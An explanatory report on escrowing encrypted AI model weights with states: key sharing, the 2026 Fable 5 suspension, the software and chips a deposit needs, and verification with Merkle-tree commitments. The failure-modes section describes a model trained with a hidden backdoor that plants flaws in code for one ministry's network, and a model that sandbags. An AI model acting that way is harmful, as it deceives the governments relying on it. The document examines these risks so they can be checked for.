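# Verifying that escrowed encrypted AI model weights are genuine and usable

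## What is an escrowed AI model, and what could be wrong with the sealed copy?

An escrowed AI model is a copy of a trained model that its developer encrypts and hands to outside parties under an agreement that sets when someone else may open it. The practice comes from commercial software, where a supplier leaves its source code with a neutral third party so that a customer can keep a system running if the supplier goes bankrupt. With advanced AI, the customer would be a state, and the event it fears is usually an order from another government. Until the agreement allows the copy to be opened, the state has a claim on a file it cannot read and must decide how much to rely on that file.

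### Weights, keys and parties

Most of the file consists of weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers a model learned in training that determine how it behaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, puts the number of weights in advanced systems at hundreds of billions to trillions. The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each one. A trillion weights take up one terabyte (10¹² bytes) at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each, and either file fits on a portable drive.

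Encryption turns the weights into ciphertext, which looks like random digits to anyone without the key. A common standard uses a 32-byte key, so a 32-byte string can control access to a terabyte of weights. Several parties can also divide the key among themselves. For example, someone can draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at the value of the key, then give each party one point on the line. Any two parties can redraw the line and read off the key, but a single point fits every possible key equally well. Curves of higher degree can require more parties to cooperate, such as six out of nine.

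Such an arrangement has four roles. The depositor, either the developer or its government, supplies the deposit, which contains the encrypted weights and whatever else the model needs to run. A custodian stores the ciphertext or holds a share of the key. The beneficiary is a state that may use the deposit if its normal access to the model ends. An inspector examines the deposit on behalf of beneficiaries, within agreed limits. One government can fill two roles. For example, a beneficiary that also stores the ciphertext at least knows that the file still exists.

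The depositor and the beneficiary have conflicting interests. The depositor wants to reveal nothing before the agreed event, and if relations sour it may prefer that the deposit never work. The beneficiary wants to be certain that the deposit will work, but it would also benefit from an early look at a competitor's best technology, so the depositor has reason to suspect every request for more evidence. Inspectors are useful only while both sides trust them. In a modest precedent from software, Microsoft lets qualified government authorities review its source code in secure "Transparency Centers", including one in Ireland (Microsoft, 2026).

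### Why a state would want a deposit

Few countries can build a leading model. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. It argues that everyone else must either adopt foreign systems and risk coercion, or go without and fall behind.

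Some proposals would ask states to accept limits on AI development in return for a share of its benefits. ICT4Peace (2026) argues that no binding regime on extreme AI risks will win broad support unless access is part of the bargain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes access to advanced chips as the inducement. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) pair technology transfer with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants governments to cooperate on shared standards in exchange for shared access, according to Fortune (2026).

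Access in such bargains usually means sending requests over the internet to the developer's machines and receiving answers. The weights never leave the developer's control, and whoever runs the machines can end access in minutes. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list coercion among the main problems with sharing AI's benefits, since a powerful state can use the benefit to press a weaker one into policies against the weaker state's interests. A country that has dismantled its own programme is especially vulnerable because it cannot quickly rebuild what it gave up. A deposited copy of the weights would give it a model to run after access ends.

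### The suspension of June 2026

Until recently, a cut-off of this sort was mostly hypothetical. On 9 June 2026, the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the directive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

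Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users worldwide but kept its other models running. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* says the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, and also cites an unnamed White House official who called the controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

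Access returned in stages, starting with US organisations. In a letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but left the ban on Fable 5 in place, as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, but the company was still negotiating access for international partners. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

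Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the episode a wake-up call, Tom's Hardware reported. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described it as the "kill switch" made real, and added that hosting data and computing power on French soil might help in negotiations but would not stop Washington from switching off an American service. A local data centre is little protection if the company that operates it must obey a foreign order, so the beneficiary needs a copy it can run without the company.

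It is less clear that a deposit would have helped in June. Several governments would have had to agree to open it, and engineers would then have had to install an unfamiliar model on suitable machines, which could well have taken more than nineteen days. The case for escrow is stronger for a long cut-off, and the conditions for one remain. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October the administration had a framework for AI models but had not published it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) lists several unknowns, including whether the framework bars sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer could not lawfully make a deposit abroad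 without an exemption.

### The Forethought proposal

The most concrete published design predates the suspension. Forethought, a research organisation, published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* in January 2026 and labelled it as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. The note sketches a joint project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The nine suggested founding members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to each founder, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would hold 52% of the votes on ordinary business but could not decrypt the weights alone.

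The stated purpose is to guard against American defection, such as a US seizure of the data centres once AGI exists. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for those data centres for the same reason. This differs somewhat from a deposit that a state opens when a supplier cuts it off, because it mainly restrains the strongest partner. The mechanism is much the same, though, and six of the other eight founders could in principle unlock the weights over American objections.

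Forethought proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible" and leaves much of it unspecified. "Parts" could mean pieces of the ciphertext or shares of the key. Shares of the key are the more natural reading, because a two-thirds rule would not work if the ciphertext were simply cut into nine pieces: losing any one of them would leave the model incomplete. Neither the main text nor the draft treaty in the appendix describes how a member would check that its part belongs to the real model. This gap is serious because a company subject to American law would probably seal the model, and the other eight governments would have to rely on its work. The project would contract development out to one or more companies, and Forethought's examples, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are all American or American-owned.

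No state appears to hold an escrowed copy of a leading model's weights as of December 2026. The nearest thing is Microsoft's promise in April 2025 to store back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland, and to give European partners the legal rights to use it if a court ever forced the company to suspend services. In February 2026 Microsoft was still saying that it "will store" the copies. The promise covers ordinary software, which is easier to check than weights because programmers can read the code, compile it and look for what is missing.

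### Five ways a deposit can fail

Encrypted noise looks exactly like an encrypted model of the same size, so the beneficiary may not learn which one it has until it opens the deposit, when the depositor is least likely to answer questions.

First, the deposit could hold the wrong model. A depositor could seal last year's version, or a cheaper imitation made by distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce much of a large one's performance. This could also happen by mistake, because product names don't reliably identify weights. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls Fable 5 the "smaller sibling" of Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic states that the two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. An agreement that promised "Fable 5" would have to specify whether it meant the weights or the whole service, including the separate classifiers,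 which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic trained an improved classifier during the suspension, so the service that returned on 1 July differed slightly from the one withdrawn on 12 June.

A deposit can also hold the right model but be incomplete. If a developer stores a terabyte of weights as a thousand one-gigabyte files, one missing file is only 0.1% of the total but may make the rest unusable. This can happen by accident, such as when an engineer forgets a folder or a custodian's disk degrades.

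The model may not run even if every file is present. The key might not match the ciphertext, or the weights might work only with the developer's private software or on a type of chip that the beneficiary does not own. A government with too little computing power could load the model but serve very few people with it.

Sabotage is harder to detect, because a sabotaged model runs and seems good. Its developer might have trained in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, a model could write sound code unless a request mentions a certain ministry's network, and then insert a flaw. Testers who do not know the trigger will almost never produce it by chance. A model could also sandbag, performing below its real ability by its own choice or its developer's design. The beneficiary would then get a working model that is worse than the one it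 was promised.

The last failure is that a deposit can go out of date through no one's fault, as developers release better models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, catch up. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capability. Even a genuine, complete copy could therefore lose much of its usefulness within a year.

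### What an inspection gives away

The depositor has good reasons not to let the beneficiary check the sealed copy by looking inside. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and no later agreement can take it back. Researchers have shown, according to Fortune, that someone with access to the weights can always find a way past any guardrails trained into them. That person can also leave out any classifiers that run alongside the model. Mythos 5 was open to only about 200 firms in early June, and a leaked copy would entirely undo that restriction for its developer and the US government.

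In general, the more an inspection tells the beneficiary about the sealed model, the more it exposes what the depositor is protecting. Publishing only the file's size reveals nothing of value, but a file of noise of the same size would pass. Letting an inspector put questions to the sealed model provides evidence of its ability, but enough answers would help someone train an imitation. Decrypting one percent of a one-terabyte deposit exposes ten gigabytes of real weights and leaves the other 99 percent unseen. Decrypting the whole file would settle whether it is complete, but the deposit would no longer be sealed.

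Even full disclosure of the weights would not settle whether the model had been sabotaged. Inspectors in a source-code reading room study instructions that people wrote, whereas training sets a model's weights automatically. An inspector reading through a trillion of these numbers has no practical way to tell what most of them do.

### Hashes, commitments, proofs and protected chips

Cryptographers have tools that loosen this link between learning and revealing, though none of them removes it.

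A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing any bit of the file produces a completely different hash. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-page letter or a terabyte of weights. A developer can also arrange hashes in a Merkle tree, which lets someone check one piece of a large file against a single published value.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a file's content without revealing it. Suppose Ann wants to record her guess about a coin toss in advance but keep it secret until the coin lands. She writes "heads" followed by a long random number, publishes the hash of the two together, and reveals both after the toss. The random number stops anyone from discovering her guess by hashing "heads" and "tails" and comparing the results with her hash, and Ann cannot change her guess without changing the hash.

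A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, a colour-blind man has one red ball and one green ball, which look the same to him. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks a friend whether he swapped them. They repeat this twenty times. If the friend saw no difference between the balls, the chance of guessing right every time would be about one in a million. Twenty right answers therefore convince the man that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

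A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that can run code on secret data and sign a report, called an attestation, of what it ran. Microsoft sells a version called Azure Confidential Computing, which keeps customers' data encrypted even during processing. In an escrow, such a chip could decrypt a deposit internally, count the weights, and release only the total and the attestation. The beneficiary would then be trusting the manufacturer to have built the chip properly.

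## What must be deposited besides the weights for the model to run?

A file of weights does nothing until a program written for that model loads it onto suitable chips, turns a user's text into numbers and turns the output back into text. Customers of a commercial service never see these steps. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) divides such a service into five layers: the model, the software that runs it, the interface that customers connect to, the application that assembles each request, and the use of the output. The provider operates the first three. A state that received only the weights would have to rebuild almost everything else.

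### The files that make the weights run

Weights are usually stored as large, named tables of numbers. Running the model also requires architecture code, which sets the order in which a computer combines the tables, and configuration files, which hold settings such as the number of layers. Both are hard to guess. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and 896 "experts", or sub-networks, of which it uses 16 for each token (a word or part of a word). *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, describes other departures from the usual design, such as layers that compress everything read so far into a fixed-size record. An engineer without the architecture code would have to rediscover these choices by trial and error. Some mistakes, such as a table of the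 wrong size, would stop the program at once. Others are harder to notice, since a model with one wrong setting may still write fluent text but reason badly.

The tokenizer converts text into numbered tokens and back. If it gives "bread" the number 5,312, the model learns in training what tends to follow 5,312. A different tokenizer might give that number to "tax". With the wrong tokenizer, the model's input and output would both be nonsense.

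A chat template then arranges the tokens, marking where the operator's instructions end, where the user's message begins and where the model should start its reply. For most models the template is a short text pattern, but Kimi K3's is a Python program. Kimi K3 also needs a second program to separate its output into reasoning, answer and requests to use tools.

Developers also compress weights to save memory. Most of Kimi K3's weights use a format called MXFP4, which stores each weight in four bits and gives every block of 32 weights a shared scale. If the stored value is 3 and the scale is 1/64, the real weight is about 0.047. Without the scales, an engineer could compare the weights within a block but not tell how large any of them is. The format also affects the deposit's size. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* lists an earlier Moonshot model at about 2 terabytes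 in a 16-bit format and 594 gigabytes in a four-bit one. An agreement should name the format because rounding to fewer bits permanently discards detail.

Inference code loads the weights, schedules requests and produces the tokens. It relies on kernels, which are small programs tuned for particular chips, and on specific versions of much other software. Kimi K2.6, for example, needs one common library at version 4.57.1 or later, but earlier than 5.0.0. On Kimi K3's first day, vLLM offered it only as Docker images, which package a program with all the software it depends on, and some of that software had not yet been officially released. Users of open-weight models can download whatever they lack, but a beneficiary might have lost access to the American sites that host these files, so its deposit should contain the complete image rather than a list of links.

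The draft model is easily forgotten. It is a small, separate model that predicts several tokens ahead so that the large model can check them all in one pass. On 16 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, Kimi K3 produced 118 tokens per second for a single user without a draft model and 370 with one. Inferact, a company that worked on the vLLM release, trained this draft model separately. A deposit without the draft model would still work, but at about a third of the speed for a single user.

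### The software around the model

A commercial product places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation, and small changes to it can affect the model's performance. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and its final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

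The same account describes a worse fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. In March, engineers tried to save time by clearing Claude's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every turn, and users complained that the model was forgetful. Code reviews and automated tests missed the fault, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The service that outside programmers use to reach the models was unaffected. A beneficiary could likewise have the right weights on a working server and still get poor results because of a fault in the software built on top of the model.

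Tool and agent software turns a model's output into actions, such as running code or searching files. Without it, a model can describe a repair to a ministry's network but cannot make it. RUSI regards this software and the operator's skill as crucial in cyber operations. It cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that built its own software for use with a commercially available model, and in late 2025 used the two to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

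A test of the model's ability would not reveal that its safety classifiers were missing, because the model will answer questions perfectly well without them. The depositor may insist on including them. They need their own weights, settings and computing power, and the inventory should list them separately.

### The same weights on different hosts

Open-weight models show how much the software and settings matter, because many companies run the same weights. In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a school mathematics contest, running it 32 times on each company's servers. Willison (2025) reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that the median score was 93.3% on several hosts, 83.3% on Amazon's and 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored requests for high reasoning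 effort and used medium instead. After Microsoft fixed this, its score also rose to 93.3%. CompactifAI had the lowest score, 36.7%, but it sells compressed versions of models, so its weights were probably not quite the same.

The difference was even larger for Kimi K2, a Moonshot model with a trillion weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer sent it about 4,000 test requests, many of which required a tool call. Moonshot's official service made 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones, while the engineer's own vLLM installation made 218 valid calls. The main cause was a missing setting in the chat template, which adds the marker that opens the model's reply. vLLM had discarded the setting as a security precaution, without warning, and without the marker the model often continued in plain text when it should have called a tool.

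Moonshot corrected the template, and the total rose to about 1,000. More than 300 calls were still malformed, partly because the published weights don't include the "Enforcer" that Moonshot's service uses to prevent the model from calling tools the user has not offered. The service also relabels old tool calls in the conversation to suit the model, which the published weights don't do either.

Moonshot AI turned its tests into a public check on other companies that host its models. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* says the precision of Kimi K2's tool calls varies between hosts. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls such differences widespread and traces many odd benchmark scores to wrong settings for how randomly the model picks each token.

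Developers make these mistakes with their own models too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's account of a bad August and September:

- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on 25–28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
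- A fault in the compiler, the software that translates code for the chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The weights were sound in all three cases. In a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Competent engineers introduced most of these faults by accident, so if an opened deposit performs badly, the beneficiary cannot infer that the depositor cheated. But a depositor that wanted to weaken the deposit could leave out one template setting and later call it an oversight.

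### Reference outputs, documents, licences and people

Reference outputs are the best protection against this ambiguity. Before sealing, the depositor runs the model on a fixed set of inputs and stores the answers, preferably with the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token. After opening, the beneficiary runs the same inputs and compares the answers. Even a correctly installed model can give different answers to the same question, so the comparison needs repeated runs and a statistical test. Moonshot's checks are a useful template. They cover settings, reading text in images, other visual questions, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming, and took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

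The deposit agreement also has to define what the depositor must supply. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) specifies a hosted model by its family, version, number format, serving settings and interface behaviour, such as the form of tool calls. The agreement could copy that list and add the system prompt and classifiers. The operating documents should explain how to install each item, which versions work together and how to recognise known faults.

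A beneficiary state could have every file but no right to use some of them, so it also needs licences. The developer can license its own code, but other companies may own parts of the inference software, and an American export order could forbid engineers from giving technical help. The state would want the licences and export permissions to take effect when the deposit is sealed, since it could hardly negotiate them during a cut-off.

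Running the model also takes trained staff, who can't be encrypted and deposited like the other items. The engineer who fixed Kimi K2 on vLLM had help from Moonshot's staff, who explained the model's behaviour and changed its files. A beneficiary that opens a deposit during a dispute may not have such help. It could keep a team in practice by running a large open-weight model on the chips it has set aside.

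### How many chips would a state need?

Kimi K2's weights take up about a terabyte at one byte per weight (the FP8 format). Wu and colleagues report that the official guide gives 16 H200 or H20 chips as the smallest unit that can run this version with a context (the text a model can consider at once) of 128,000 tokens. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, which would leave only about 130 gigabytes for the software and the record of each conversation. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*, a related model with four-bit weights, which take up less memory, runs on eight H200s even with twice the context.

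Kimi K3 is larger, and its weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes at four bits per weight. The vLLM team says that running it requires at least eight NVIDIA B300 chips, eight AMD MI355X chips, or sixteen of NVIDIA's older B200s. The model barely fits on the eight B300s.

Those are the minimums for running the model at all. For serving many people, NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* reports tests on a demanding workload in which an AI agent typically reads 64,000 tokens and writes 400 at each step, with 90% of the tokens it reads cached from earlier steps. The table scales up the best result for each chip to two hypothetical users. The first is a ministry of 10,000 staff, with 5% running an agent at the busiest moment (500 sessions). The second is a country of five million people, with 1% doing so (50,000 sessions).

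| Chip | Chips in NVIDIA's test | Sessions at once | Chips for the ministry | Chips for the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 32 | 4 | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| GB200 | 32 | 28 | 576 | about 57,000 |
| GB300 | 16 | 36 | 224 | about 22,000 |

If a GB300 costs $50,000, including its share of the server, the ministry would need about $11 million of hardware and the country about $1.1 billion. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the country would also need about 44 megawatts of electricity.

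These numbers could easily be several times too high or too low. Short conversations need far less computing than agents do, and if only one person in a thousand had a session running, the country's total would fall by 90%. But the computing needed could also be higher, because NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 figures are based on the draft model's accuracy on programming, which is much better than its accuracy on creative writing. The sealed model may also be larger than Kimi K3. A ministry's service still looks affordable for most governments, but a national one would require building a large data centre in advance.

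A small service also runs a model made of many experts inefficiently, because each expert gets little work unless the software pools requests from many users. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes spreading Kimi K2 over 128 H200s for this reason.

Once the chips and software are ready, starting the model is fairly quick. NVIDIA says to allow several hours to download Kimi K3 and tens of minutes for the first launch. But buying thousands of chips after a cut-off could take many months, and the government that ordered the cut-off might block the sale.

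### A deposit tied to one chip

The H200 performs poorly in the table partly because it has no circuits for four-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA also tested it without a draft model. It generated only about 40 tokens per second for each user, against a target of 50. A beneficiary that bought H200s for an earlier deposit could therefore find that a new one runs on them but is of little practical use.

Moving to another manufacturer's chips can be harder. Kernels compiled for an NVIDIA chip will not run on an AMD one. The cloud company Vultr's guide to running Kimi K2.5 on AMD chips requires a development version of vLLM. It also splits part of the model across four chips instead of the usual eight, because AMD's software did not support giving each chip eight of that part's 64 units.

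Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, and each type needs its own optimisations. A deposit with code for only one type would be useless to a state that could not obtain those chips. It could also become unusable if the beneficiary's chips wore out and the manufacturer no longer made or supported them. Since American companies design all three types, an export order could cut off the model, replacement chips and software updates together.

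The depositor could reduce this risk by supplying code for two manufacturers' chips and a plain version that uses no chip-specific kernels. The plain version would be slow, but engineers could adapt it to other hardware and use the reference outputs to check their work. vLLM already includes portable alternatives to some of its fastest Kimi K3 kernels. A developer might object that readable code reveals more about its methods than a compiled program does, but the code could stay encrypted along with the weights.

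### Lessons from software escrow

Commercial escrow agents have dealt with incomplete deposits for decades and sell several levels of checks. The cheapest is a file listing, in which the agent confirms that the files open, contain no viruses and match the supplier's list. A more thorough check is a test build, in which engineers follow the supplier's instructions on a clean computer and try to turn the source code into a working program. This catches problems that a listing misses, such as a library that existed only on the original programmer's machine. In a full run, engineers install the program and compare it with the version the customer uses.

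Escrow vendors report that failures are common. Iron Mountain, for years one of the largest agents, advertised that well over half of the deposits it analysed were incomplete and that most needed more input from the developer before they would compile. The company was selling these checks, and customers who bought them may have had reason to worry, so the rate among all deposits could be much lower. Still, the host tests with Kimi K2 and gpt-oss make it believable that AI deposits would often have similar problems.

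For a model, the equivalent of a test build is to load the weights on a clean set of chips using only the deposited files, with no internet connection and no help from the depositor's staff. A fuller version would be an acceptance test, an agreed set of runs that the deposit must pass before it is sealed. Testing a model is harder to do safely than ordinary escrow checks, where the agent can open the files, because the machine running the model needs the decrypted weights and someone might copy them.

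A government may know little about a deposit made for its benefit. When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced a plan in April 2025 to keep back-up code in Switzerland, he did not specify which code, as The Stack noted. Microsoft strengthened the legal side in November 2025 by signing an agreement with Delos Cloud, an SAP company set up to run Microsoft's cloud for German public bodies. TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* reports that Delos gained the right to use the necessary Microsoft code if a non-European government restricts the service. Delos and its French counterpart, Bleu, also agreed to help each other in a crisis, according to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025).

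These agreements cover licences and, to some extent, staff. Neither Microsoft nor Delos appears to have published an inventory of the Swiss copies, a schedule for updating them or the result of any test build. Delos would be a natural party to attempt a test build, since it has the emergency rights and is supposed to run the software if Microsoft cannot.

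## How does a published hash fix which weights were deposited?

An inventory lists the files in a deposit but does not show whether their contents have changed. To make changes detectable, the depositor can publish a commitment to the files on the day of sealing, and whoever opens the deposit years later can recompute it and compare. A single SHA-256 hash of the whole deposit would be enough for this, but checking it requires reading every byte, and the depositor wants to keep the bytes secret until the deposit is opened. A Merkle tree lets an inspector check one small piece at a time.

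### Building the tree

Take a deposit of 1 TiB (2⁴⁰ bytes, about 10% more than a terabyte). The depositor:

1. cuts it into pieces of 1 MiB (2²⁰ bytes), which gives 2²⁰ or 1,048,576 pieces;
2. draws a random 32-byte number, called a salt, for each piece, and hashes the salt together with the piece and its position;
3. joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes;
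4. repeats the pairing until one hash remains, after 20 rounds.

The depositor publishes the last hash, called the root. The hash of piece *i* is H(0 ‖ *i* ‖ saltᵢ ‖ pieceᵢ), and the hash of each pair of hashes is H(1 ‖ left ‖ right), where ‖ means "joined end to end". The labels 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a piece of data. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a system for proving which model answered a request, hashes the same four ingredients (label, position, salt and content) to record a model's computation.

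In a tree with eight pieces, the depositor can prove that piece 3 belongs to the deposit by handing over the piece, its salt and three hashes: the hash of piece 4, the one covering pieces 1–2 and the one covering pieces 5–8. The inspector hashes piece 3 with its salt, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and should arrive at the published root. Eight pieces need three hashes because 8 is 2³. A deposit of 2²⁰ pieces needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the number of pieces adds one more hash, or 32 bytes.

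Computing the root is fast enough to be practical. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing an 8.6-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, 1 TiB would take about 55 minutes. In its best layout, the paper's GPU version was 11 to 269 times faster because thousands of threads can hash separate pieces at once.

### Binding and hiding

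The beneficiary needs the root to be binding, so that the depositor cannot swap in another model later. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) defines binding to mean that any efficient attacker has only a negligible probability of finding two different models with the same commitment.

A Merkle tree has this property because hash collisions, in which two different inputs give the same hash, are hard to find. If a depositor could produce two different versions of piece 3 that both passed the check, both chains of hashes would end at the same root, so there would have to be a collision at some step. A brute-force search for a collision in SHA-256 takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) notes that the difficulty of finding collisions is the only assumption the scheme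 needs. However, if a deposit is meant to last for decades, its hash function may become insecure in that time.

The depositor cares more about hiding. As with Ann's coin toss, an outsider can test a guess about an unsalted piece by hashing it. Guessing is impractical for most of the file, since 1 MiB of four-bit weights holds about two million numbers. But a configuration file may have only a few thousand plausible versions if the outsider knows the usual layout and is unsure only of the number of layers and experts. A laptop could hash them all in under a minute. A rival could also test whether the developer had copied tables from an open-weight model, and a thief could confirm that stolen weights were genuine.

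Such people can learn little from the root alone, because they would have to guess the entire deposit correctly to reproduce the root. Opening a piece makes guessing easier. In the eight-piece example, the proof for piece 3 contains the hash of piece 4, so anyone who sees the proof can test guesses about piece 4 against that hash. With a salt, every guess would also have to include the right 32 random bytes. Each piece needs its own salt because opening a piece reveals its salt.

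The depositor can store a million salts in 32 MiB or derive them all from one 32-byte secret. The encrypted deposit should include either the salts or the secret, because without one or the other the beneficiary could open the deposit but not recompute the root.

### One root for the weights, another for the ciphertext

The tree above covers the plaintext, meaning the unencrypted weights. Custodians hold only ciphertext and cannot compute that tree's root, so the depositor should build a second tree over the encrypted pieces. Anyone with a copy of the ciphertext can check it against the second tree's root without the key. This lets a custodian detect a failing disk and lets several custodians confirm that they hold the same file.

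When the depositor re-encrypts the same weights under a new key, for instance after a custodian leaves, the ciphertext root changes but the plaintext root stays the same as long as the salts do. The plaintext root is therefore the better long-term identifier for the model, and the one to compare with any model that someone tests or serves.

Publishing a plaintext root and a ciphertext root doesn't prove that the ciphertext is an encryption of the plaintext. A depositor could publish the plaintext root of its best model next to the ciphertext root of a terabyte of noise. To let an inspector check the link, the depositor has to encrypt each piece separately, using a different key for each, derived from a master key. The depositor can then release the key to one piece without releasing the others. The inspector checks the encrypted piece against the ciphertext root, decrypts it, and checks the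 result and its salt against the plaintext root.

This establishes the link for only one piece out of a million. To cover the rest, inspectors have to open a random sample, or the depositor has to supply a proof about the ciphertext that works without the key. The check also doesn't show whether the custodians' master key would produce the same piece key.

### One model, many files

A hash identifies exact bytes, but an agreement covers a model, and the same model can be stored as many different files. Most computers store the number 1 as the bytes 00 00 80 3F in the usual 32-bit format, as 80 3F in a common 16-bit format, and as 38 in a common 8-bit one. A developer that trains a model in 16 bits and serves it in four has two sets of weights under the same product name, and their root hashes are unrelated. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large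 Machine Learning Models*, point out that a developer must hash and sign a model again after every round of fine-tuning, quantization (rounding to fewer bits) or pruning.

Storage causes the same problem even when no weight changes. Engineers split a large model into shards across many chips, and a data centre with a different number of chips may split it differently. Converting the files to another format also changes the bytes.

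The same weights will generally have a different root hash under each of the three methods that Gan and Ghodsi describe for hashing a model already in a GPU's memory. The first method copies all the tables of weights into a continuous block and cuts it into pieces of 8,192 bytes. The second cuts up each table in place, and the third builds a small tree for each layer and then joins the trees. For a given method, the hashes were identical on four types of NVIDIA GPU.

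An agreement therefore needs a canonical form, a rule for writing out the model so that everyone hashes the same bytes. *TAO* (2025), a system for checking neural-network computations, sorts the tables by name and writes out each one's raw bytes, number format, shape and stride. The shape is necessary because 24 numbers could be a 4 × 6 table or a 6 × 4 one. The stride records the order in which the table is laid out in memory, such as row by row or column by column. For escrow, it would be safer to require one storage order than to record whichever was used, because two copies of the same table stored in different orders could hash differently.

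The canonical form should cover more than weights. *TAO* builds another tree for the model's structure, and Song's commitment includes the tokenizer, templates, hidden prompts and rules for choosing each token. Kimi K2's problems with tool calls show why this is worthwhile. If the root covered only the weights, a depositor could remove one template setting and the deposit would still match the root.

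Publishing a hash for every layer would make a mismatch easier to locate but would also reveal the number of layers, which Song treats as secret. A hash tree over equal-sized pieces of the weights reveals only their total size.

### Converting one form into another

A developer may need several forms of a model, such as a 16-bit master copy and a four-bit version for each type of chip. The depositor can publish a root for each and state how it made one form from another. The statement would name the conversion program, its version and settings, and any data it used, and the deposit would include them all. An inspector with temporary access to the master copy could then run the program and check whether the output has the published root.

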